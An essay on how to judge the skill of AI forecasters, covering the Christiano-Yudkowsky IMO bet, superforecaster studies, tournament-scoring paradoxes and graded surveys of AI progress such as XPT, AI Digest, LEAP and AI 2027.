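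The percentages are slightly tidier than what the two men first said. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano initially recorded the forecasts as below 8% and above 16%, then settled on a flat 16% for Yudkowsky after emailing him. Christiano's first figure for himself was below 4%. He raised it after looking at actual problems and medal thresholds, according to his comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a copy of a prediction-market page. If he had stayed at 4%, the same gold medal would have shifted the odds toward Yudkowsky fourfold instead of twofold.

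The deadline was also somewhat unclear, because Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano meant an AI built before that summer's exam. The market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

If there had been no gold, the odds would have moved only 1.1-fold in Christiano's favour. If Yudkowsky's 16% was exactly right, the two would need to make about 87 independent bets on the same terms before the odds in his favour typically reached 20 to 1.

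Even a twofold shift may be too large for deciding whose view of AI to trust. A commenter on the post thought the shift should be closer to 1.05-fold, because neither man had put much work into the question. Christiano largely agreed, saying that the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, while observers wanted to know whose underlying model was right. Suppose there is an even chance that the two numbers came from the men's wider views of AI, and that otherwise both would have said 12%. The gold then shifts the odds between those views by a factor of 0.14/0.10, or 1.4.

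Christiano wanted a larger set of bets, but he and Yudkowsky managed only one, even though they disagreed about a great deal and were well motivated to find questions. They could not find another clean disagreement that would be settled in time. Yudkowsky had named several things he thought Christiano expected more than he did, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on rapid growth, but noted that Yudkowsky could hardly collect until just before the end.

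### Do the best forecasters stay the best?

Tournament organizers can ask far more questions, then check whether the winners keep winning. The top forecasters in any ranking tend to have been both skilled and lucky. Their luck won't carry over to the next round, so on average their scores will fall back towards everyone else's. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and the size of the fall shows how much of the first ranking was luck.

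From 2011 to 2015, Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, competed in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence agency sponsored. Each year it selected the top 2% of its forecasters as superforecasters. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers and colleagues, 2015) reports that they stayed highly accurate for two years in a row, over hundreds of questions, where regression to the mean would have been expected. There was some regression, since about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, but hardly any would have kept it if the rankings had been pure luck.

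The superforecasters kept performing best partly because the project put them into elite teams, and working in a team improves forecasts by itself. In Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues' *Bias, Information, Noise* (2021), which analyses the same tournament, trained forecasters had an average Brier score of 0.19 when they worked alone and 0.14 in ordinary teams. Superforecasters scored 0.08 in the comparison with trained teams, so teamwork can't easily explain all of their advantage, but it probably explains some of their consistency.

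In *An IRT forecasting model*, Bo, Budescu and colleagues (2017) followed 130 of the project's most active forecasters into its fourth year. Their Brier scores from the first three years accounted for 37% of the variation in their fourth-year scores, a correlation of about 0.6. A forecaster who had been two standard deviations better than average could therefore expect to be about 1.2 standard deviations better in the fourth year. That is a lot of lasting skill, but a judge should discount an impressive record by roughly 40%, and by more if it is short.

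This kind of test can work for AI questions that resolve within a year, though less reliably. The tournament asked about bond yields, the Syrian civil war, Arctic sea ice and Ebola, so no one could do well through a single lucky assumption. In AI, a forecaster can do well for several years by betting on one trend, so a judge would need to see how they do when the trend changes.

This test can't be applied to timelines, because someone who forecasts when human-level AI will arrive gets at most one result. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, recommend starting with thousands of forecasters and at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months. A good record on such questions is a weak reason to trust a person's timeline. The superforecasters who expected the most expensive training run by 2024 to cost only $35 million had earned their title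 mostly by forecasting short-range geopolitical events.

### Why the winner may be about the hundredth best

Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated a tournament to see how well a judge would do by trusting the winner of a single round. The tournament had 100 questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 5% to 95%, and 300 contestants whose typical errors ranged from zero to 30 percentage points. In one-on-one comparisons, a contestant whose typical error was five points smaller than another's had about a 75% chance of the better score, and one whose error was ten points smaller had about a 90% chance.

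The overall winner, however, was most often around the hundredth most accurate of the 300 contestants, and the very best forecasters never won. The best all gave nearly the true probabilities, so their scores were nearly the same, and together they had about as much chance of a lucky result as one person. The less accurate contestants made different errors from one another, and there were so many of them that someone's errors were bound to lean mostly toward what happened.

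Aldous illustrates this with 100 events that each have a 50% chance. A perfect forecaster gets a total Brier score of exactly 25. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random averages 26, with a standard deviation of about 1, and so beats the perfect forecaster about 15% of the time. Someone who says 30% or 70% at random averages 29, but with a standard deviation of 1.83. In a field of 300, Aldous expects the winning score to be about 23, and wouldn't be surprised if the hundredth or two-hundredth best forecaster won.

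The effect weakens when nobody is very accurate. If typical errors run from 15 to 45 points, better forecasters do win more often than worse ones, but the winner is still one of the very best less often than most people would guess. AI forecasting is probably closer to this case, since even good forecasters are likely to be far from the true probabilities.

Aldous also acknowledges that it is unrealistic to assume contestants make independent errors. People who read the same evidence tend to be wrong in the same direction. In a version where half the contestants always guess too high and half too low, a near-perfect forecaster is likely to win if the number of events that happen is close to what the events' probabilities imply. If unusually many or few happen, some of the biased contestants do better. That version still treats the questions as independent. With AI questions, a common cause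 such as cheap compute makes a lopsided set of outcomes much more likely, so a consistent optimist or pessimist wins more often.

Forecasters who care mainly about winning can make skill harder to tell from luck. MacKay points out that when only first place counts, contestants who are slightly behind have a reason to state bolder probabilities than they believe. Satopää and colleagues suspect that some superforecasters did something similar by cutting forecasts of about 5% to nearly zero in the last days before a question closed. AI forecasters face much the same temptation because whoever called a big event gets public attention, even though there is no formal first prize.

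For AI, the paradox is a good reason to consider everyone near the top of a tournament instead of only the winner, and to wait for a second tournament. It doesn't give a judge a way to find the best forecaster from one tournament.

### Allowing for the difficulty of the question

Average Brier scores are unfair when people answer different questions, because someone who forecasts only easy questions will look better than someone who attempts hard ones. Item-response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams, tries to correct for this by estimating people's skill and the questions' properties together.

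In a standard version for right-or-wrong answers, a person with skill θ answers a question correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates people of different skill. If a question has average difficulty (b = 0) and a is 2, a person one unit above average skill has an 88% chance of getting it right, and a person one unit below has a 12% chance. If a is 0.1, their chances are 52% and 48%, so their answers are almost no evidence of their skill.

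Bo and colleagues adapted the method to probability forecasts, using Brier scores in place of right and wrong answers and giving more weight to questions that better distinguish skilled forecasters from less skilled ones. They fitted it to data from 241 very active forecasters and 157 questions in the Good Judgment Project. Its skill estimates accounted for 39% of the variation in fourth-year scores, compared with 37% for plain Brier scores. That is a small gain for a much more complicated method, though the method also separated superforecasters from the rest more clearly.

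The model fitted 22 of the 157 questions poorly, and these had an average discrimination of 0.3, compared with 2.3 for all the questions. Of the 20 that the researchers could classify, 13 ended in a change from the status quo, compared with 19 of 132 among the rest. Bo and colleagues conclude that some events are inherently unpredictable and cannot separate better forecasters from worse ones. If so, the surprising outcomes that make forecasters famous may be among the worst tests of their skill.

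That conclusion needs care when the subject is AI, because the model estimates a question's discrimination partly from whether people who do well on other questions also do well on it. Suppose most of the strong forecasters in a tournament share a mistaken belief that AI will improve slowly, and the outcome of one question goes against it. The model may treat that question as uninformative and give little credit to the few who got it right. They may have been lucky, or they may have understood AI better than everyone else, and we can't tell which from the pattern of scores alone.

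Item-response models could help with the short-range AI questions that many people answer, especially when forecasters choose their own questions. Atanasov and Himmelstein also describe a version that adjusts for when each person made a forecast, since forecasting gets easier as the resolution date approaches. A fair comparison between a 1988 timeline and a 2020 one would need this adjustment. But the model needs many people answering many overlapping questions, and only a handful of people published dates for human-level AI in 1988.

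### Bias, information and noise

Satopää and colleagues divide the causes of a poor record into too little information, bias and noise. In their example, someone tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads. Without further information, the right answer is 25%. A forecaster who learns the result of the first toss should say 50% after heads and 0% after tails, and these better forecasts reflect *information*. One who wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time will start at 36%, which is *bias*. One who mistakes the result of an unrelated toss for the first will also switch between 50% and 0%, but this switching is *noise* because it is unrelated to the outcome.

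The model by Satopää and colleagues compares forecasts with outcomes over many questions to estimate a group of forecasters' bias, noise and information. In the Good Judgment Project, training, teamwork and the selection of superforecasters all improved accuracy, and noise reduction contributed the most in each case. For superforecasters compared with untrained individuals, less noise accounted for about half of the improvement that the model could explain, less bias for about a third, and more information for the rest. The researchers conclude that superforecasters' accuracy depends more on disciplined, consistent judgement than on unusual skill at interpreting the news.

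If the tournament is representative, the forecasters with the best long records may avoid changing their probabilities for irrelevant reasons, while having much the same information as everyone else. People usually praise a successful AI forecaster for seeing something others missed, though that may not explain the best long records.

The model estimates averages for groups, so it can't show whether this is true of any particular person. It uses between 87 and 191 questions per comparison and assumes that the questions are independent. Satopää and colleagues partly checked that assumption. The average correlation between people's forecasts on one question and their forecasts on another was only 0.12, and the questions were so varied that their outcomes were probably only weakly related. They also found in simulations that moderate dependence did little harm.

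AI questions could depend on one another much more strongly, and then bad luck would look like bias in the model. In the earlier example, 85% of milestones happen in a good period and 55% in a bad one, so the forecaster who says 70% has no bias. But she appears to have underestimated progress by 15 points on every question after a good period, and to have overestimated it by 15 points after a bad one. Researchers would have to compare several such periods to tell her apart from someone with a real bias.

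Noise is easier to study without waiting for outcomes. A researcher could ask the same person for the same timeline in two different forms, a few weeks apart, and compare the answers. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues find that simply averaging many people's forecasts improves accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise. Averaging does little to correct a bias that everyone shares, so a survey of a thousand AI researchers can produce a stable median that is wrong by decades.

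### Scoring people before the answers arrive

Atanasov and Himmelstein review several ways to identify skilled forecasters without using outcomes, for tournaments whose questions are few or take years to resolve. Judges can look at how often people update their forecasts, or test their numeracy and open-mindedness. They can also score people by how close their forecasts are to the consensus of the other forecasters, on the theory that skilled forecasters tend to agree with one another. Atanasov and Himmelstein rank these scores close behind past accuracy as a sign of skill.

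Scoring by consensus is the most practical of these for AI timelines, since it needs only one round of forecasts, but it fails when the consensus is badly wrong. In the December 2024 survey on when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, the median answer implied roughly a 4% chance by November 2026. Scored against that consensus, a forecaster who said 4% would have received a perfect zero, and one who said 40% would have received a penalty of 0.13. Once AI had solved such a problem, the first forecaster's Brier score was 0.92 and the second's was better, at 0.36.

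## What do scored forecasts of recent AI progress show about who has skill?

Nobody can yet score forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, so *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six months to two years away. Several groups had already asked similar questions, and many of the outcomes are now known. Informed people clearly did better than the public, but it is much harder to tell which informed people did best.

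### Two surveys, six years apart

In 2016 Katja Grace, who studies forecasts about AI, surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The 352 who replied gave the years by which they thought AI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being able to do each of 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a high-school history essay.

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded the answers in 2023 and at first found their accuracy astonishing. By his count, the median date was too late for six milestones and too early for six others. Only one result fell outside the researchers' stated range. They had been 90% sure that AI would by then beat the best human players of the mobile game Angry Birds, and it had not. They had expected the history essay in 2023, which Alexander judged exactly right.

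The overall score is more modest. Rounding each median answer down to a 10%, 50% or 90% chance that AI would manage the task by early 2023 gives a Brier score of 0.21, while answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The difference is less than one standard error, even if the 32 tasks were independent, though the rounding probably made the researchers' score slightly worse. Randomly shuffling their dates among the tasks gives a score of 0.31, so they did know something about which tasks were easier.

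Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same wording and about 740 researchers, of whom only 45 had answered the first time. This time, AI managed nine tasks before the median forecast date and none after it. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being done so early.

AI had already done three of the nine tasks when the survey went out. For example, it had beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but the researchers expected it to reach that level in 2027. AI first managed five other tasks with ChatGPT, three months after the survey, and the researchers' median forecasts for those were between four and ten years away. The researchers may have misjudged the first three because they assumed that a survey about the future wouldn't include old achievements, but that can't explain their forecasts for the other five.

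Alexander suspects that the researchers were mostly reporting how hard a task sounded. Suppose people always say that a medium-hard task is seven years away. In 2016 they will name 2023, and in 2022 they will name 2029. If AI does the task in 2023, the 2016 group looks brilliant and the 2022 group looks foolish, although both reasoned in the same way. The surveys partly fit this account. Between 2016 and 2022, the expected date for the median task moved three years later. It would have moved six years if researchers had always said the task was the same number of years away, and not at all if they had kept naming the same date.

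The 2016 success probably owed a lot to luck. The researchers' errors went in opposite directions, since AI mostly mastered language and coding tasks earlier than they forecast, and games and laundry later. They also forecast that AI would prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals in 2066. That forecast still looked fine in 2023, when AI had not yet done so, but AI was proving such theorems by 2026. When Grace asked about human-level AI in two ways that she considered equivalent, the median answers were 2061 and 2138. People with a worked-out view of AI progress would not change their answers by 77 years because of the wording.

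The 2022 result also exaggerates how much worse the second group was, because five of its nine misses came from a single product. If language models had stopped improving for a few years, those forecasts might have looked sensible. The researchers' errors on the three tasks that AI had already done are stronger evidence of poor skill, since they needed no luck to get those right.

### Four surprises and 169 people

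The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in the same year. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 superforecasters and experts worked through four stages over four months. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results. Three are scores on tests for language models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (general academic knowledge) and QuALITY (understanding long passages). The fourth is an Olympiad gold medal.

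| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' probability divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | – |

If each result counts as a yes-or-no event, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. Both are much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every event a 50% chance. The superforecasters also gave AI a much lower probability of winning Olympiad gold than even Christiano, who gave it 8% and lost his bet.

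The experts still did better than the superforecasters in every row. If the four results were independent, an observer could multiply the ratios in the last column and favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four results depended on language models improving quickly. If they count as a single surprise, the right figure is between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1, which is a modest reason to trust the experts more about AI.

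Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that forecasts no change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. So the rules' success over the whole tournament doesn't show that they would have forecast AI well. Still, a forecaster who can't beat a simple extension of the current trend has not yet shown much skill.

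Combining people's forecasts worked better than choosing among forecasters. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than the gap between the groups. There is weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but they didn't beat the trend.

The tournament's organisers had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose views on long-term risks to trust. They found correlations close to zero between accuracy scores and estimates of the risks by 2100. With 169 people, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.08, so a true correlation of 0.1 could easily have gone undetected. Luck in the scores also weakens the measured correlation. If three quarters of the variation in accuracy over 38 questions is luck, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and views on risk would show up as 0.15. The result rules out a strong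 link between measured accuracy and views on risk, but there may be a weaker one between those views and skill.

### What would optimism about everything have scored?

The participants made the opposite mistake about climate technology, which progressed more slowly than they expected. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

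The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. The experts in the two fields were presumably mostly different people, so this optimism may be common among specialists, who tend to be enthusiastic about their own subject.

Someone with no special knowledge could give an 80% chance to fast progress on every question. If the four AI results count as fast and the two climate results as slow, this person's Brier score is 0.04 on AI, far better than either group's, and 0.64 on climate technology. The average over the six questions is 0.24, about the same as the 0.25 earned by answering 50% every time. With equal numbers of AI and climate questions, it would be 0.34. A judge who looked only at the AI questions would think this person was by far the best forecaster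 in the tournament.

The superforecasters answered both sets of questions. They expected progress to be too slow in AI and too fast in the other set, so they had no general bias against new technology, and something about AI in particular misled them. When people now want credit for having expected fast AI progress, it is useful to check what they expected at the time from fusion, self-driving cars or carbon capture.

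### One year ahead

Around the start of 2025, a website called AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress over the coming year. It recruited mainly through social media and its own newsletter, and 421 people took part. According to Epoch AI, 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected AI to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. The participants therefore expected much faster progress than the researchers Grace surveyed.

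| Question | At the time of forecasting | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
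| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts of the five test scores look accurate. The whole group's forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect, but partly because it combined answers given before and after OpenAI announced its o3 model. The announcement came while people were still answering and raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25%. The median of the earlier answers was about 30% too low, and the median of the later ones was about 10% too high.

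The forecasts were furthest off on revenue, partly because the survey gave an out-of-date figure for OpenAI. Many people who explained their answers expected revenue to double or triple. Even tripling from the correct end-of-2024 total of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion, but revenue grew 4.8-fold.

Forecasters in the survey also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers its models posed. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three, so the median forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as the 0.25 from answering 50% to every question. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so nobody could score that question. Three questions are too few to show much about the forecasters' skill.

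The forecasters judged their own uncertainty quite well. Some gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the answer, and an average of 77% of the ranges did so across the seven questions in the table. The share was highest for SWE-Bench Verified, at 87%, and lowest for revenue, at 58%. Hundreds of people supplied these ranges, but they were all forecasting the same seven numbers, so this is a much smaller test of calibration than it seems.

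The survey is most useful for comparing people with different timelines. Those who expected AI to outdo human workers by 2030 had an average forecasting score of −0.014 on the five tests, and those who expected it later averaged 0.059, where higher is better. Individual scores ran from about −6 to 2, so the difference is tiny, and it isn't statistically significant (p = 0.39). People with early timelines forecast higher test results, on FrontierMath for example, but they weren't more accurate.

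Accuracy over one year is very weak evidence of whose timeline to believe. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect test scores to rise quickly and still have a late timeline, because they think the tests are a poor guide to real work. How well the tests reflect real work is a large part of the disagreement between Eli Lifland, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the company Mechanize and has argued that human-level AI is decades away.

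Cotra came third out of 421, which is some evidence that a person can forecast a late date for transformative AI, as she did in 2020, and still understand near-term progress very well. But only ten questions had answers, and ranking that high on so few takes luck as well as skill. None of the ten tested her estimate of how much compute transformative AI would need.

### Nearly everyone too slow

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces LEAP, a larger and more regular project also run by the Forecasting Research Institute. LEAP surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts included computer scientists, economists, people from industry and staff of policy think tanks.

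Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, compared its forecasts and others with what had happened by October 2026. On his account, the superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and the AI experts also underestimated it, but by less.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro (difficult programming), end of 2026 | Average well below 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
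| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | About 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a software task, in hours of skilled human work, a model can complete 80% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that gave a starting figure of 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

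Todd also underestimated progress, though by less than most forecasters. He reviews five of his formal forecasts. In three, the outcome fell within his stated range, and the other two forecasts were much too low. He thinks only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly. He says anyone who expected their six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done well.

Company leaders do well when forecasts are scored by how many years they were off, but badly when they are scored by whether they met their deadlines. If a chief executive says that something will happen in six months and it takes eighteen, the forecast is off by a factor of three but only by one year. A researcher who had said ten years would be off by eight and a half. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website by AI Forecast Ledger, scores by deadlines. Of the five prominent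 predictions it had settled by September 2026, it marks four as missed. Three of these came from company leaders: Dario Amodei of Anthropic on AI writing 90% of code, Sam Altman of OpenAI on AI agents joining the workforce, and Elon Musk on AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

The ledger consists of the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are likely to be the rashest, so its 20% success rate isn't a fair estimate of how accurate company leaders are. The problem with Todd's rule of thumb is that company leaders have the advantage of seeing unreleased models first, but they also have products to sell and money to raise, which gives them a reason to promise fast progress whether AI is improving quickly or slowly. To separate the effect of early access from that of the sales incentive, a judge would need a complete list of what they promised, including promises made before periods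 when AI improved slowly.

### The scenario that ran at three-quarters speed

In April 2025 Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how AI might develop up to the end of 2027. In it, AI takes over all coding at the leading company and then improves itself to superintelligence during that year. The story contains many checkable numbers, and the writers have publicly graded them.

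In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compare how fast each quantity has moved with the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. If the scenario has a test score rising by 20 points in a year, and the rise takes 16 months instead, progress is running at 75% of the predicted pace. They put the overall pace at about 65% in February. A note added in July raised this estimate to about 75%, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a range of 70% to 90%.

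These percentages depend on several choices. In February, averaging over categories of prediction gave between 58% and 66%, while the mean of the individual predictions was 75% and their median was 84%. Progress on METR's measure of task length was 104% of the pace in the writers' model, but only 66% of the pace on the graph they originally published, which contained an error. For the later update, they also removed old predictions, including the test scores for mid-2025. One of those was among the scenario's worst misses. It predicted that the top score on SWE-Bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual top score was 74.5%. Removing predictions like this one could explain some of the apparent speed-up since February.

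Still, the scenario has done well for such a bold forecast. It put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $18 billion, and the real figure was about $20 billion. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when, according to Todd, Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. It was wrong about politics and public opinion. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects into one, which apparently has not happened, and a survey shows no rise in how much the public cares about AI.

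The scenario shows the course of events its writers thought most likely, which is not the same as a median forecast, so they may not have expected AI too soon even if events are running at 75% of the predicted pace. Suppose a forecaster gives some milestone a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, and spreads the other 43% over later years. A story about her most likely future would be set in 2027, the most likely single year, even though she thinks there is an 80% chance that the milestone will arrive later and her median is 2030. The most likely date will usually be earlier than the median when a milestone could come a little sooner than expected or much later.

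Lifland's median forecast for an AI that codes better than the best people was 2030, while the model behind the scenario gave December 2028. The writers calculate that if progress continues at 75% of the scenario's pace, a similar milestone will arrive in mid-2027, later than in the scenario but earlier than Lifland's median. He does not expect this, and still thinks 2030 looks better than the model's date, partly because a shortage of training data may slow progress.

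The distinction would be a convenient excuse if the writers had thought of it afterwards. A forecaster could publish a dramatic scenario, take credit if it comes true, and say it was only the most likely path if it doesn't. To test the writers fairly, a judge should score the probabilities they gave and use the scenario mainly to see whether they understood the order and causes of events.

### How much of this was one surprise?

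Most of the errors since 2024 occurred because that year's speed-up continued, which Todd had not been sure would happen. Scores in mathematics, programming and computer use all rose faster than most people had forecast.

A choice between two growth rates is enough to explain the whole disagreement between the experts' and Todd's forecasts of task length. To get from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to the experts' 3.4 hours at the end of December, the length has to double about every seven months, which is roughly the long-run rate that METR had reported in 2025. Todd's forecast of 6 hours for the same date implies doubling about every four months, which is close to the faster rate since 2024.

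Someone who chose the faster rate would also tend to be right about programming tests, mathematics tests and probably revenue. Because these questions are correlated, five such successes are little more evidence of skill than one. In Todd's review, company leaders came nearest the truth, followed by AI experts and then superforecasters. That is also roughly how the groups rank by how fast they expected AI to improve. If progress had returned to its earlier rate in 2025, much the same forecasts would have put the superforecasters first and the company leaders last.

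Bad luck excuses the early forecasts more than the late ones. In early 2025 the faster trend was about a year old, and a sensible person could have thought it as likely as the old trend to hold. By April 2026 it had lasted for about two years, so a median forecast that assumed a return to the old rate needed a justification. The panel did have some bad luck that spring, because Mythos was a bigger step than usual. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, it was above even Anthropic's own long-term trend.

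People with early and late timelines may score about the same when the trend matters less. They did in the AI Digest survey, where the questions covered only one year and many people answered after seeing o3's results.

Superforecasters have also changed their minds more than experts have. LEAP asked 264 experts and superforecasters in the summer of 2025, and again the following spring, how much AI will matter by 2040. They answered on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Superforecasters now expect AI to manage eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, two years earlier than the experts do. If progress stays fast, superforecasters could rank above experts in a 2028 review, partly because they learned from their mistakes.

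### Jobs and growth

Cautious forecasters have done better on the economy. Todd notes that most people, including him, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. Altman's forecast about AI agents joining the workforce and Hinton's about radiologists both failed. The AI Digest forecasters, who were close on most of the test scores, expected the share of Americans ranking technology as the country's biggest problem to rise to five times its level before the survey, but it hardly changed.

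Epoch AI quotes the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, who observed that models become impressive as fast as people with early timelines expect, but useful only as fast as people with late timelines expect. Revenue doesn't fit this pattern, because it grew faster than even the optimists in the survey predicted, and companies are unlikely to pay so much for something useless. But $30 billion a year is tiny compared with the roughly $30 trillion the American economy produces, so AI companies can multiply their revenue several times before it shows up in national statistics.

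Cautious forecasters deserve only a little credit so far for predicting that GDP would carry on as usual for 18 months. That was an easy forecast, and the no-change rule in the 2022 tournament would have produced it too. It also barely separates the cautious from the bold, because most of them agreed on it. If one forecaster gave a 2% chance of a large effect by October 2026 and another gave 10%, the absence of an effect favours the first by only 1.09 to 1. It would take about eight equally calm years, with the same two forecasts each time, for the odds between them to reach 2 to 1.

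Forecasts of economic effects may also be worse because forecasters have less data. AI companies publish test scores with every new model, but good measurements of how AI affects jobs are scarce, and Epoch AI thinks this is part of the reason its forecasters did worse on real-world effects. The tournament's questions for 2030 will provide some better tests. They cover labour-force participation in rich countries, the share of American GDP that comes from software and information services, and whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that human-level AI exists. The superforecasters gave the Bostrom question a 1% chance and the experts 9%, so the result would favour the experts by nine to one if he has affirmed it, and the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to one if he hasn't.

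## How can a forecaster's reasoning be judged apart from the outcome?

A forecaster's timeline usually rests on smaller claims about chips, spending or what a given amount of compute can do. A judge can check some of these claims years before the outcome is known, and can use other methods to test the reasoning that connects them. Judging by the outcome alone may take decades and gives only one result per forecaster.

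### Scoring the parts

Suppose a judge asks two forecasters whether compute will keep growing at its present rate for five years, and whether AI will reach some milestone by then. Forecaster A gives the trend a 50% chance of continuing, and the milestone a 90% chance if the trend continues and 10% if it doesn't. Forecaster B gives the trend a 90% chance of continuing, and the milestone a 50% chance if it does and 10% if it doesn't. A's overall forecast for the milestone is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 50%, and B's is nearly the same, at 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 46%.

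If the trend continues and AI reaches the milestone, their logarithmic penalties (lower is better) are:

| Forecast | A's penalty in bits | B's penalty in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone (headline) | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| Trend continues | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| Milestone, given the trend | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Trend and milestone together | 1.15 | 1.15 |

Each forecaster gave the pair of events 45%, so their total scores are the same. Scoring the parts separately shows that A understood AI and B understood hardware. The logarithmic score suits this comparison because the penalties for the parts add up to the penalty for the pair, so splitting a forecast shows where the forecaster lost points without changing the total.

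One result for each part of a forecast is still weak evidence. Given the trend, A put the chance of the milestone at 90% and B put it at 50%, so its arrival favours A's understanding of AI by only 1.8 to 1. The method works better when the same part can be checked repeatedly, as the growth of compute can be every year.

The outcome doesn't always test every part of a forecast. If the trend stops, the result favours A by five to one, because A gave that a 50% chance and B gave it 10%. But the result doesn't test A's 90% estimate, which applied only if the trend continued.

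The forecaster must also have written down the separate estimates behind the forecast. Cotra published figures for spending, price and algorithms, so critics could find the one that was furthest off. A forecaster who publishes only a date may look better because critics have only one thing to attack.

### Rerunning the forecast with the right inputs

When a forecast comes from a model, a judge can rerun the model with actual inputs in place of the assumed ones and check whether it gives the right answer. Suppose a forecaster thinks that every tenfold increase in compute adds ten points to an AI system's score on some test. The score is 40 and she expects a tenfold increase, so she predicts 50. If compute instead grows a thousandfold, the rerun gives 70. If the actual score is also 70, she was wrong about compute growth but right about its effect on the score. If it is 50, her original forecast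 was correct only because she underestimated compute growth and overestimated its effect.

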